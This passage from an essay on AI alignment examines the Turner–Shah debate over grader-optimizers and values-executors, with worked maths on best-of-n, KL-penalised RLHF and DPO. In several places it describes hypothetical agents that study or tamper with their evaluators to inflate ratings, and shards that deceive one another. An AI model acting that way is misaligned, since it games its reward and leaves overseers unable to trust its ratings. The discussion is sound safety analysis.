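Turner then applied this to the diamond agents. Suppose training rewarded one agent for making the diamond evaluator output a high number, and another for getting diamonds. The first would have learned tricks and facts about the evaluator, and would freely come up with plans like studying its code. The second would have learned about diamonds. It might stumble on a plan that fooled its evaluator, but nothing in its training would have made it good at thinking of such plans. Turner said he would be surprised if the second agent proposed an attack on the evaluator, and not very surprised if the first did.

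Turner used the same idea to explain why people rarely try to fool their own judgement. People mostly want to be happy, not to get a high reading from some internal happiness evaluator, so their habits of thought have formed around things that make them happy, such as friends and food, rather than ways to corrupt the reading. In his view, an approval-directed agent's habits of thought would form around its overseer's approval.

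This reply gives a reason to expect the generator to differ. Values influence it through the agent's history, even though no line of the printed program applies a value to it. Turner later admitted that his original answer to Shah was wrong because it changed the evaluator and not the sampler, and he apologized for criticizing Shah after Shah had accepted that answer.

The example is less direct evidence for shard theory than it may seem. As Turner describes it, caring about animals led the activist to spend her time in certain ways, and that experience taught her to think of sanctuaries. A bookkeeper who had worked at the same charity for twenty years without caring about animals might think of sanctuaries almost as readily. If values work like the candy rules, they can also directly affect a person's next thought while she is planning. To tell these two effects apart, one would have to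 change what someone cares about and see how quickly her ideas change. Her ideas should lag behind her new values, possibly by years, if they depend only on what she has learned, but some should change at once if her values also act directly.

The prediction about diamonds is easier to test. Researchers could train one agent on the diamonds it collects and another on the reading of a diamond counter, then compare how often each proposes to tamper with the counter. The comparison would be meaningful only if tampering were possible in training and sometimes raised the reading. Otherwise neither agent would have had a chance to learn about it.

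### Whether the case depends on training

Shah said he did not really disagree with any of this but did not see why it mattered. Turner kept pointing to details that the simple description left out, but had not shown that they changed the conclusion. If the argument was now that different training produces different generators, the comparison between the two kinds of agent depended on training. But Turner's essays had mostly compared agents that already had their motivations, without explaining how they got them.

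Shah first asked about this with the two imaginary children. He granted that a child who really values working hard avoids the trouble with exploits. But he asked how the mother produces that child and not "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy looks just as good at first, but then he enrolls in harder and harder courses and his grades keep getting worse.

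The same can happen with diamonds. Suppose that during training the agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the trainers reward it because they can't tell the difference. They are then training an agent to value pictures of diamonds, and its generator will learn to propose plans for getting pictures, through the same process Turner describes. Shah concluded that trainers need a way to find out what an agent is really doing, whichever kind of agent they hope to produce. Turner proposed training a pretrained model by rewarding it for collecting diamonds, and he acknowledged that this left real questions open.

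Shah also accepted that the choice of generator affects safety. He considered replacing the sampler in Turner's program with a search for the input the evaluator would score highest. He agreed that this agent would be more likely to find a plan that fooled the evaluator. But he attributed this to the new search procedure, which considers a different range of plans, and saw no reason to say that the agent had become a grader-optimizer. He recommended that any planner stay close to the kinds of plans its evaluator has experience with.

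Shah responded similarly to another apparent advantage of values-executors. Turner had pictured a grader that sees only finished plans, such as an instruction to synthesize a particular DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Such a plan could easily fool a grader that had no information about the sequence's purpose. In a values-executor, the evaluator can draw on the information the planner used to choose the sequence. Shah agreed, but said that designers could also show a separate grader all the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the system's entire training history. This matters for the strong form of Turner's claim because an evaluator that follows the reasoning as it develops is still an evaluator, even though it does much more than score complete plans.

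Near the end of the exchange, Turner summarized how hard he thought each of them considered the two approaches:

| Task | Turner on grader-optimizers | Shah on grader-optimizers | Turner on values-executors | Shah on values-executors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the intended motivation into the agent | Very, very hard | Hard | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once the motivation is there | Extremely hard | Very hard | Hard | Hard |

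If Turner described Shah's view correctly, both thought values-executors were easier at the second stage, and they disagreed most about the first. Turner suggested that they had resolved much of the disagreement, since they seemed to agree that his program was not a grader-optimizer and that approval-directed agents were. Shah replied that he did not agree. He still had no coherent concept of a grader-optimizer that included approval-directed agents but excluded the program, so he could not say which step of Turner's argument he rejected.

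In a parallel thread, a commenter who was apparently Shah wrote that the two kinds of agent certainly differ, and that he was unsure only about which one people should want to build.

### An evaluator made of a billion patterns

Byrnes asked whether the properties Turner attributed to shards set them apart from evaluators. One of these properties is tolerance of damage. According to Turner, a person who loses a few of her candy rules still values candy, but a small flaw in an evaluator can be disastrous.

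Byrnes replied with an evaluator that has the same tolerance. Imagine a billion patterns, each with a grade attached. To score a plan, the evaluator compares it with every pattern and takes a weighted average of their grades:

score(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ(p) gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ(p)

Here mᵢ(p) is how closely plan p matches pattern i, gᵢ is that pattern's grade, and wᵢ is its weight. Byrnes said one could probably throw out a few of the billion patterns without affecting how the evaluator works, and the arithmetic supports him. If the grades run from 0 to 10 and the plan matches all the patterns about equally, deleting a thousand of them changes its score by at most about 0.00001.

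The evaluator is much more fragile when a plan matches very few patterns. Suppose a strange plan matches only twenty, ten graded 0 and ten graded 10, so its score is 5. If the ten low-graded patterns disappear, its score rises to 10. A shard made of several thousand small rules would have the same weakness when only a handful of them were active.

Byrnes's example shows that Turner can't use tolerance of damage to separate shards from evaluators. Anything that adds up many small contributions has that tolerance, including the formula for an agent's next thought, which sums shard influences. But tolerating the random loss of some parts is different from withstanding a search for plans where the remaining parts give the wrong answer. Turner's main claim was that a value does not have to withstand such a search, because the agent has no reason to carry one out.

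Byrnes suspected that Turner really objected to simple evaluators that are never updated, that have to judge an enormous range of plans, and that can't consider features such as a plan's "sketchiness". An evaluator that learns and notices sketchy plans could avoid many of the same mistakes as value-child. Byrnes also thought that the conflict between an agent and its designer would remain whatever the parts were called. After the two talked, Turner decided that much of the apparent disagreement came from his own unclear writing.

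### Separate features that come in degrees

Another commenter doubted that agents divide into two natural kinds. On this view, what Turner calls caring about something is a bundle of separate features: planning with a world model, which agents with bad goals do too; searching near a starting point rather than across the whole space of plans; generating plans with informed heuristics rather than blindly; having a world model that predicts the agent's own behavior well ("if I start talking about topic X, I'll get distracted"); and having a goal that people want the agent to have. An agent can have any combination of these, each to a greater or lesser degree.

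Someone could change each feature of Turner's program separately without changing the diamond shard. Sampling five million modifications at a time and taking the best would make the search much broader. A sampler that strung together random actions would use no knowledge of how to get diamonds. A world model that left out the agent could not predict that a plan would damage the agent's judgement. Each change would make the agent behave differently, but none corresponds neatly to a switch from a values-executor to a grader-optimizer.

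The commenter also noted that informed heuristics may miss some ways of getting reward, especially in situations they were not trained on. This limits the agent in much the same way as staying near familiar plans does. The agent could be safer because it overlooks some exploits, but it will also overlook some good plans.

Turner partly agreed. He thought people working on AI safety should talk much more about mechanisms and less about words. But he doubted that distance from a starting point was the right way to describe the limits on an agent with values, since such an agent could end up considering some "crazy impressive" plans. He still saw a natural division between grader-optimizers and values-executors, though he admitted he had no good definition of a values-executor either.

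The list of features is more useful than the pair of labels for working out what a particular agent will do, but it leaves out the question the agent asks when it judges a plan, which the labels were supposed to capture. The agent that asks how many diamonds there will be and the agent that asks what rating it will get could have the same breadth of search, heuristics and ability to predict themselves. They would still disagree about whether to make the evaluator's output infinite.

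### Concepts for producing things and for testing them

Another comment borrows two terms from mathematics, calling concepts used to produce things covariant and concepts used to test them contravariant. Recipes, blueprints and probability distributions can produce examples, while constraints, yes-or-no questions and utility functions are used to judge existing ones. In machine learning, generative models and classifiers differ in the same way.

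People often have a concept for judging something without having one for producing it, or the reverse. Someone may recognize a good limerick but be unable to write one. A child can follow a recipe for bread without being able to tell whether the loaf is any good. If values are partly concepts for producing things, calling them evaluation leaves out some of what they do.

The commenter thought that concepts for testing usually depend on concepts for producing. Checking whether a room is tidy, for example, requires an idea of rooms and the things in them. This makes it plausible that producing will be important in building AI systems with good values. But the commenter also described search as a way to turn a test into something that produces, since anyone with a test for tidy rooms and enough patience can keep rearranging the furniture until the room passes. The commenter also could not think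 of a way to learn new and useful things without testing at some point. A program that reliably did good in the world would be a way of producing goodness, but engineers could not write it by hand, and training it would involve judging what it did. The commenter therefore doubted that the trouble with tests could be avoided.

When someone asked whether values are closer to recipes than to utility functions, the person who replied, apparently Turner, said "Yeah, kinda". He disliked the word "recipe" because it suggests that something else decides whether to follow it.

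In one reader's reconstruction of Turner's position, evaluation is only part of a value. On this account, a value is a circuit that sometimes responds to a situation by setting up a search for plans and an evaluator for that search. Training has shaped the circuit to set up pairs that work well, which rules out pairs where the search would predictably exploit the evaluator. The woman who marks her evenings out of ten fits this description. Wanting a good evening led her to list options, mark them, and stop at ten, so her value determined both that she would evaluate options and for how long. The reader concluded that the standard for a good pair belongs to an actor, not a critic, so the agent normally has no score for pairs that it could try to maximize.

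This is probably the best available answer to the renaming objection, because it accepts that agents evaluate and explains what else a value does. It also makes Shah's question about training more pressing, since the answer works only if the circuit has learned to choose sensible combinations of search and evaluator. The reconstruction assumes that training has produced this disposition.

### How much of the objection stands

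Shah was right about the program. It evaluates a plan every time it tries a modification, and without those evaluations nothing in it would favor finding diamonds over looking at the clock. Turner did not really deny this, and wrote elsewhere in the discussion that shards "grade and modify plans". The program therefore does not support the strong form of his claim, that scoring plans is a minor part of what values do. It fits the weak form only if we add that training has tuned the sampler.

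The objection fails if it means that nothing changes when values affect the generator. Suppose the activist and the businessman both want to raise money for a new roof on the village hall. They both use Turner's loop with the same evaluator, which rates each plan by how much money it would raise. One good idea is to sell the right to name the hall, which makes up one in five of the businessman's ideas and one in a thousand of the activist's. In a batch of five ideas, he has a 67% chance of thinking of it and she has a 0.5% chance, even though they would grade it identically.

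The gap narrows as they think longer. After a hundred batches, her chance of having thought of it is about 39%, and after a thousand it is over 99%. A difference in what comes to mind therefore matters much less when an agent considers thousands of options than when it considers a few, unless its values also rule some ideas out completely or lead it to stop looking.

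## When steering generation and scoring plans give the same result

The activist and the businessman agree on how to grade a plan but think of different plans. Two other agents could value the same things to the same degree, one through its generator and the other through its evaluator. With suitable numbers, these two agents make each choice equally often. This is the best argument that steering generation is just evaluation.

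### Three plans

Suppose the woman who gets home at six only ever thinks of three ways to spend the evening. Before her values have any effect, 60% of her ideas are a film (plan A), 30% are choir practice (plan B), and 10% are ringing her sister (plan C). The plans have value weights of 1, 2 and 6, respectively.

*Tilting* a generator means multiplying each plan's probability by a weight that reflects its value, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the products 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2 and 0.1 × 6 all equal 0.6, so each plan has a probability of 1/3 after tilting. She does whatever comes to mind first, so over many evenings she rings her sister a third of the time.

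She could get the same result by keeping her old generator and adding an evaluator that rejects some of its ideas. Ideas come to her in the original proportions, and she accepts each with a probability of its weight divided by 6, so she accepts a film one time in six, choir one time in three, and a call to her sister every time. The chance that she thinks of a film and accepts it is 0.6 × 1/6, or 10%. It is also 10% for choir and for her sister, so the plans she accepts are again split evenly. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling.

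Her evenings would look the same either way, but she has to think for longer when she scores finished plans. She accepts only 30% of drafts, so she needs 3.3 on average for each plan she carries out. Of the 2.3 she rejects, about 1.7 are films and the rest are choir.

The two designs also respond differently to interference. Suppose someone swaps the evaluator's weights for films and phone calls overnight. The woman who accepts and rejects drafts now watches a film on 84% of evenings and rings her sister on 2%. The woman with the tilted generator has no evaluator to tamper with, so her choices don't change. The two agents are therefore equivalent in what they choose but not in how they are built. An experiment on a woman's thinking could show where her values act, which a record of her choices alone could not.

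Her values raise the chance of ringing her sister from 10% to 33%, which is also a factor of 3.3. The more strongly an evaluator has to favor plans that rarely come up, the more drafts it goes through. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) relates the number of drafts to the distance between the original and final distributions. In that model, the decision-maker also adjusts its generator, making each action it accepts a little more likely to come up again, so its evaluations can gradually shape which plans it generates.

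The result would differ if steering and scoring both operated. If the woman's generator already produced each plan a third of the time and she still accepted and rejected drafts at the old rates, she would ring her sister on two evenings in three. The weak form of Turner's claim allows values to act at both stages, in which case they count twice unless something compensates.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) propose a similar process as a general model of choice with limited resources. Their agent draws options from a distribution that reflects its prior knowledge and takes one that passes a random test based on value. They simulated it with a million options. As the test became stricter, the number of options the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion, while the value of its choices rose more and more slowly. An agent that already knew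 the best option would inspect only that one, so its generator alone would determine the choice.

### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* means drawing n candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. If the woman chose this way, she would ring her sister whenever the idea came up at least once in n drafts. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| How she chooses | A: film | B: choir | C: sister |
|---|---|---|---|
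| First idea, original generator | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| First idea, tilted generator | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Best of 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| Best of 10 | 0.6% | 34% | 65% |
| Best of 50 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With four drafts, she rings her sister about as often as she would with the tilted generator, but she goes to choir much more. With fifty, she almost always rings her sister, which is good only if plan C deserves its score and is not an exploit. With the tilted generator, she rings her sister a third of the time, however many evenings pass.

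Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores. If ringing her sister had a weight of 600 instead of 6, the best-of-n rows would not change, but the tilted generator would produce that plan 98% of the time.

It is a little unfair to compare fifty drafts with one mild tilt, since tilts can be stronger too. Squaring the weights, for example, takes plan C from one third to two thirds. A fairer comparison matches the two methods by how far they move the original generator. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for a new generator π and an original generator q is

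KL(π‖q) = Σₚ π(p) log( π(p) / q(p) )

The divergence is zero when π and q are identical, and it grows as π favors plans that q rarely produces. It is 0.24 for the tilt to one third each and 1.24 for best-of-10. A tilt with the same divergence as best-of-10 would give about 8% films, 18% choir and 74% calls to her sister. These shares are much closer than one third each to the 0.6%, 34% and 65% that best-of-10 gives.

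With more possible outputs, the two methods can be closer still. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that they become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the text is produced. It also compares the methods numerically on randomly chosen distributions, allowing both the same divergence from the original. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between them never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5, and in the three-plan example it is 0.12. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to text in which each piece depends on the one before, and derives how far apart the methods are per step as the text gets long.

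People often estimate the divergence of best-of-n with the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. In the example of the woman's evenings, the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000, but even an agent that always rang her sister would have a divergence of only log 10, or 2.3. Once she is almost certain to choose plan C, drawing more candidates hardly changes her behavior, but the formula's estimate keeps growing.

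Neither method can find a plan that the generator never produces. If it never occurs to the woman to get on a train and surprise her sister, that plan has a probability of zero, which no weight can raise, and no number of drafts will include it. Tilting is therefore too narrow a model of shards in one respect. Turner's candy rule gives the planner a new subgoal, which could lead to plans it would never have reached otherwise, and no finite weight on the old generator can describe that change.

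### Reading a score off a generator

When tilting does apply, it also works in reverse. Suppose that a generator π is related to a baseline generator q by

π(p) = q(p) · exp( v(p)/β ) / Z

Here v(p) is the value of plan p, β is a positive number that sets how gentle the tilt is, and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by q(p), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

v(p) = β · log( π(p) / q(p) ) + β · log Z

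The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A generator is an implicit evaluator in the sense that anyone who knows how often it and the baseline produce each plan can work out a score for every plan.

With β = 1, the ratios π/q for the woman's evenings are 0.56 for a film, 1.11 for choir and 3.33 for her sister. Their proportions are 1 to 2 to 6, so the calculation recovers her original weights exactly.

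Developers rely on this relation when they train language models on human preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they first train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the language model close to its starting point q, they subtract a penalty for moving away. With r(p) as the reward for output p, training tries to maximize

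J(π) = E_π[ r(p) ] − β · KL(π‖q)

Two lines of algebra show what the best π is. Let π* be the tilted generator q(p)·exp(r(p)/β)/Z. Substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero. Ideally, then, this training produces the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for sequences of actions by an AI agent, so the result covers plans as well as single answers.

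In the woman's case, let β = 1 and the reward be the logarithm of each weight. Her unchanged generator scores 0.39. Always ringing her sister earns the highest reward but incurs a large penalty, so it scores −0.51. Tilting the generator so that each plan has a probability of one third scores 0.59, the highest possible score.

Without the penalty, the best generator would produce only plan C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They compare training with the penalty to updating a belief, with q as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Developers can train a model toward the target, or they can leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable outputs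 as it produces them, as the woman does when she turns down films. Shah and Turner's disagreement is partly about the target, because it concerns what values an agent should have. Whether those values act on the agent's generator or its evaluator is a question about the method.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the identity to avoid a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start with pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. They assume that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward:

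P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

They then replace each reward with its expression in terms of π and q. The awkward constant β·log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other, training minimizes

−log σ( β·log[ π(y₊)/q(y₊) ] − β·log[ π(y₋)/q(y₋) ] )

Suppose people prefer calling the sister to watching a film six times out of seven, and β = 1. Before training, π equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the formula predicts that people will choose each plan half the time. Training makes calls more likely and films less likely until the formula predicts that people will choose the call six times out of seven. This happens when the model's odds of generating a call rather than a film have risen sixfold, from 1:6 to 1:1. The model's probabilities now reflect people's comparisons of finished answers, although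 no one built a separate evaluator.

### Why the identity does not settle the dispute

The score in a tilted generator depends on the baseline, which someone has to choose. This weakens the critics' argument that values in the generator may be a form of evaluation because every tilted generator contains a score.

The woman who has each idea a third of the time seems to value her sister most, because the baseline rarely produced that idea. With a different baseline, the same calculation would give a different result even though nothing about her had changed. If the baseline produced all three ideas equally often, the calculation would show that she values them equally. If it produced a film 10% of the time, choir 30% and her sister 60%, it would show that she values the film most.

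For a language model, a natural candidate for the baseline is the model as it was before preference training. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues construct a baseline by training a model on the preferred answers. It is much harder to say what the baseline would be for a person. For the activist who thinks of sanctuaries, one might use the bookkeeper who worked at the same charity without caring about animals. The ratio of how likely each is to think of an idea would then roughly measure the effect of caring. Comparing the activist with a stranger would give a different score, because the ratio would also include the effect of everything she had learned at work.

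Rafailov and colleagues prove that if you add to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt, neither the preferences the reward predicts nor the best generator changes. The implied score can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but it can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. Turner's shards have the same limit across contexts.

Pope's point that it is uninformative to call a network a maximizer applies here. Ortega and colleagues observe in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *From r to Q* that any language model, trained or untrained, behaves optimally for some reward on each word, though that reward may be erratic. Because this mathematical description fits every possible agent, it can't show that a particular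 agent contains an evaluator.

Finally, the agent need not calculate the score or try to raise it. A model trained by DPO writes by drawing each word from its own probabilities. Calculating the implied reward of an answer also requires running the baseline model, a separate network that plays no part in the writing. Searching for the answer with the highest implied reward would be a further addition. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried something close to this by having a DPO model keep several likely continuations at once, which gave noticeably better answers. Adding such a search turns the implicit evaluator from a way of describing the generator into a working part of the system.

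Shah's objection partly holds. If an agent's generator is exactly a tilted version of some agreed baseline, a list of scores predicts its choices just as well. Turner's argument therefore requires the inner workings to affect something besides those choices, such as how long the agent deliberates, how it reacts to damage or what happens when someone adds a search. The three-plan example suggests that the inner workings do have such effects.

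### Steering one step at a time

So far we have assumed that the woman generates each plan all at once. In practice she builds her plans step by step, as value-child and language models do. To steer this process, an agent has to favor some first steps over others before it knows where they will lead.

Suppose the plan to watch a film starts with sitting down on the sofa, while the plans to go to choir and to phone her sister both start with going into the hall, where the choir folder and the phone are. The untilted generator produces the sofa as the first step 60% of the time and the hall 40% of the time. Once in the hall, she thinks of choir three times in four and of phoning her sister one time in four.

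Going into the hall has no value in itself, so its weight should be the average weight of the plans it leads to, which is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3. The sofa leads only to a film, so its weight is 1. Tilting the first step gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the sofa and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the hall, so she now goes into the hall two times in three. In the hall, the products for choir and her sister are both 1.5, so she chooses each half the time. Overall, each plan again has a probability of one third. Step-by-step steering reproduces the tilt on whole plans exactly, provided every forecast is right.

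In general, let F(s) be the average weight of the complete plans that the baseline would produce from a partial plan s. The tilted probability of a next step a, which turns s into s′, is

π(a | s) = q(a | s) · F(s′) / F(s)

In the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, β·log F is the *value function*, which forecasts future reward from the text so far. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each position from the values of the positions that can follow it. If the reward depends only on the finished answer, every preference the model shows while writing it comes from these forecasts.

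So an agent that steers well step by step needs something that serves as a judgement of partial plans. This may be an explicit estimate or just a habit, strengthened by experience, of going into the hall. Like value-child's judgements of fragments, both are evaluation in a broad sense, but neither scores complete plans.

A wrong forecast can also remove a plan before the whole plan is graded. Suppose the woman thinks of the hall as a cold place where nothing good happens and gives it a weight of 0.5 instead of 3. She then goes there only a quarter of the time and rings her sister on one evening in eight. If she always takes the more promising first step, rather than just favoring it, she never rings her sister, even though she would have rated the call above everything else.

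In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured losses of this kind in language models. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, solve math problems in steps. At each step, the model wrote several continuations, and a separate model, the verifier, scored the partial solutions. Only the highest-scoring partial solutions went on to the next step. One type of verifier estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from the partial solution, and another judged whether the latest step was correct.

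In the baseline, the model wrote the same number of complete solutions without guidance. A problem counted as solved if at least one solution was correct. The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath with the first type of verifier, on problems from a standard set graded from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5.

| Problems | Effect of guidance with 1 solution | Effect of guidance with 32 solutions |
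|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Guidance helped when the model had one attempt but hurt when it had 32. To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution many times to see which could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problems, the generator had produced at least one workable partial solution, but the verifier had discarded them all. Guidance did the most harm on hard and unfamiliar problems, where accurate predictions from the verifier would have been most useful.

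The measure somewhat favors unguided writing because it records only whether a correct solution is among the 32, not whether anyone could pick it out. It therefore tests well how many good plans early judgement removes, but it doesn't reliably show which method gives the better final answer. The verifiers also cut low-scoring partial solutions completely, whereas a tilt would have left them some chance of being continued. Yu and colleagues tried two simple ways of relying less on the verifier, and both helped.

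### A filter before deliberation

The designs so far have a generator, an evaluator, or some mixture of the two. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes an agent with a third component between the generator and the evaluator. The agent has to act while the world changes around it, and it can't weigh every option because its information may be out of date by the time it finishes.

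Their agent relies on commitments it has already made. Once it intends to read a certain book today, it no longer asks what would be the best use of the day. It asks how to get the book. Options then pass through the agent in this order:

1. A *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to complete existing plans, such as going to the library or to a bookshop. An *opportunity analyzer* proposes others when something in the world changes.
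2. A *compatibility filter* checks whether each option conflicts with what the agent already intends to do. Compatible options go on to the next stage.
3. A *filter override* checks the same options for signs that they are important enough to consider anyway. If a conflicting option triggers it, the agent reopens the plan that stands in the way.
4. A *deliberation process* weighs the options that remain and adds the winner to the agent's plans.

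Existing plans therefore affect generation by giving the means-end reasoner something to work on, and they also filter out options before deliberation. The filter tests only whether an option is compatible with those plans, so it drops an excellent option that clashes with a planned meeting and keeps a dull one that fits. In terms of tilting, it gives each option a weight of zero or one.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less work than deliberation. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time. Such a crude filter will sometimes be "leaky", letting through options that conflict, or "clogged", blocking options that don't.

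Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off with a new picture tube to fix a blank screen. If she finds that someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile, because turning it up is far cheaper than replacing the tube. In another case, she finds that the old tube is repairable and decides to repair it after long thought. Repair is slightly better, but deciding took more time than the repair saved. In a third, she ignores a spare tube slightly better than her own, which is right if comparing the tubes would have kept her from more important work.

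They call an agent cautious when it reopens a plan for a conflicting option and bold when it doesn't. No setting of the override is right every time. They add that an agent which deliberated about a conflicting option exactly when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the option without deliberating. A filter that accurate would let through only the conflicting options the evaluator would adopt, so generation and scoring would again give the same result. Real filters use little computation and are imperfect, so the agent still needs an evaluator after them.

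Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the idea in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Tileworld is a simulated grid containing obstacles, tiles and holes. An agent moves one square at a time and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear while it is thinking. The experimenters can change how quickly the holes come and go. They can also set the override so that the agent reconsiders only when a new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin.

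Pollack and Ringuette found no net benefit from filtering. Their agent could weigh its few options quickly, so removing some beforehand saved little time and risked missing a better one. They expected filtering to be more useful in an agent with more options or slower deliberation.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), in which the agent only has to reach the holes. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering it. The boldest agent finished each plan before making another, and the most cautious one reconsidered after every step. They measured each agent's score as a share of the points available.

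The bold agent did well when the world changed slowly and planning took time, because the cautious agent wasted much of its time rethinking plans that were still good. The cautious agent did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick, since the bold agent kept walking toward holes that no longer existed. Having the bold agent replan when its target disappeared recovered some of the performance it lost by sticking to its plans.

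## Whether values in the generator escape Goodhart pressure

Bratman and colleagues wanted their filter to save an agent time. Turner thinks values that act early in planning do something more important, which is to protect the agent from Goodhart pressure. He has two arguments, one about what the agent is optimizing and one about what a reflective agent will choose to think about.

### Shards as optimizers

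Goodhart pressure acts on whatever a search maximizes. Turner argues that an agent's values escape this pressure because they do the optimizing. A diamond shard uses the agent's world model and planner to get diamonds, and no part of the agent searches for plans that maximize the shard's response. Similarly, a carpenter with a slight squint may build a slightly crooked table, but he doesn't search for the table that looks best through his squint.

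In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner criticizes proposals to make an agent care about a rating and then make the rating so hard to fool that only making diamonds will raise it. He compares this to creating a sociopath who cares only about toasters and arranging the world so that he can't make toasters without making diamonds. Turner points out that nobody has found a safe rating even for simple tasks, such as copying one strawberry and then stopping. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the rating, not in the complexity of human values.

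If shards are not targets, they can have flaws without causing disaster. Turner imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects both to make diamonds even if they become superintelligent. He expects that an AI that cares about a diamond rating would not make them, however closely the rating tracks diamonds in ordinary cases. Even if a shard controlled all of someone's decisions whenever he saw a particular QR code, his life would probably turn out much the same, because he would hardly ever see it.

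Turner's argument works against a search that aims at the rating, but his own program also selects on ratings, so overrated modifications get through more often than underrated ones, whatever the agent wants. Turner accepts this, saying that the optimizer's curse comes in degrees and that nobody can avoid it completely. His argument therefore can show only that the agent has no motive to add to Goodhart pressure by looking for errors, not that the pressure disappears.

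How much Goodhart pressure remains depends on which candidates the generator produces. Shah argued that thinking of only two or three plans, instead of searching through all of them, doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because we still have to ask where those plans came from.

### Avoiding thoughts that would fool the agent

Turner's second argument is about where they come from. Deciding what to think about is a decision, so an agent's values steer it as they steer any other. He applies this to an agent that wants diamonds and can predict its own thinking:

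1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. Some of its options are plans to think. It could work on its method of making diamonds, or it could simulate hostile superintelligences in detail, which might trick it into believing that the simulation itself makes lots of diamonds.
3. Before it starts, it can predict that simulating them would produce few diamonds.
4. It therefore works on its method.

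An agent whose values shape which plans it generates never has to resist a brilliant deception, because it avoids encountering one. A grader-optimizer would run the simulation for the rating.

Vivek Hebbar proposed a similar idea in a comment that Turner quotes. Suppose an agent knows that its evaluator only roughly approximates some ideal measure of value. It considers the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever my evaluator rates highest". The agent predicts that this search would find one of the evaluator's mistakes, so the evaluator gives the plan a low rating. An agent can therefore use its evaluator to decide against searching for the plan it rates highest. Turner liked the comment, though he thinks that people have no underlying ideal measure and that their values are shards "all the way down, and all the way up".

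Turner also answered an objection he imagined Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, would raise, which is that an agent considers more options as it gets smarter, and this should bring the curse back. Turner replied that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, for the same reason its designers wouldn't want it to. He accepted that the agent then has its own alignment problem, since it must keep its future self pursuing diamonds, but he thought it would have advantages that human designers lack.

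Turner concedes that such an agent can still go wrong, for example by making an honest mistake. A reader who posts as tailcalled imagined value-child learning some popular neuroscience, deciding that surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. The operation would kill him, and Turner agreed that this would be a real case of overrating a plan. An adversary can also deceive the agent. If someone who hated hard work controlled everything value-child saw, Turner would expect the boy to think of plans that fooled him.

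The third way is for one shard to deceive another. In Turner's example, a shard for luxury goods proposes buying a golden laptop and appeals to the person's altruism by stressing that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. This is ordinary motivated reasoning, and it is also a search for a plan that an evaluator, here the altruism shard, will overrate. So the luxury shard does target the altruism shard, though the agent as a whole does not.

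Turner thinks this should stop once an agent is smart enough for its shards to reach an agreement. That may be hard, given Pope's later view that it would take too much computation for shards to make every mutually beneficial trade. Until they do, Turner's first argument applies only to an agent whose shards don't compete in this way, which excludes most people.

### Estimating what a thought is worth

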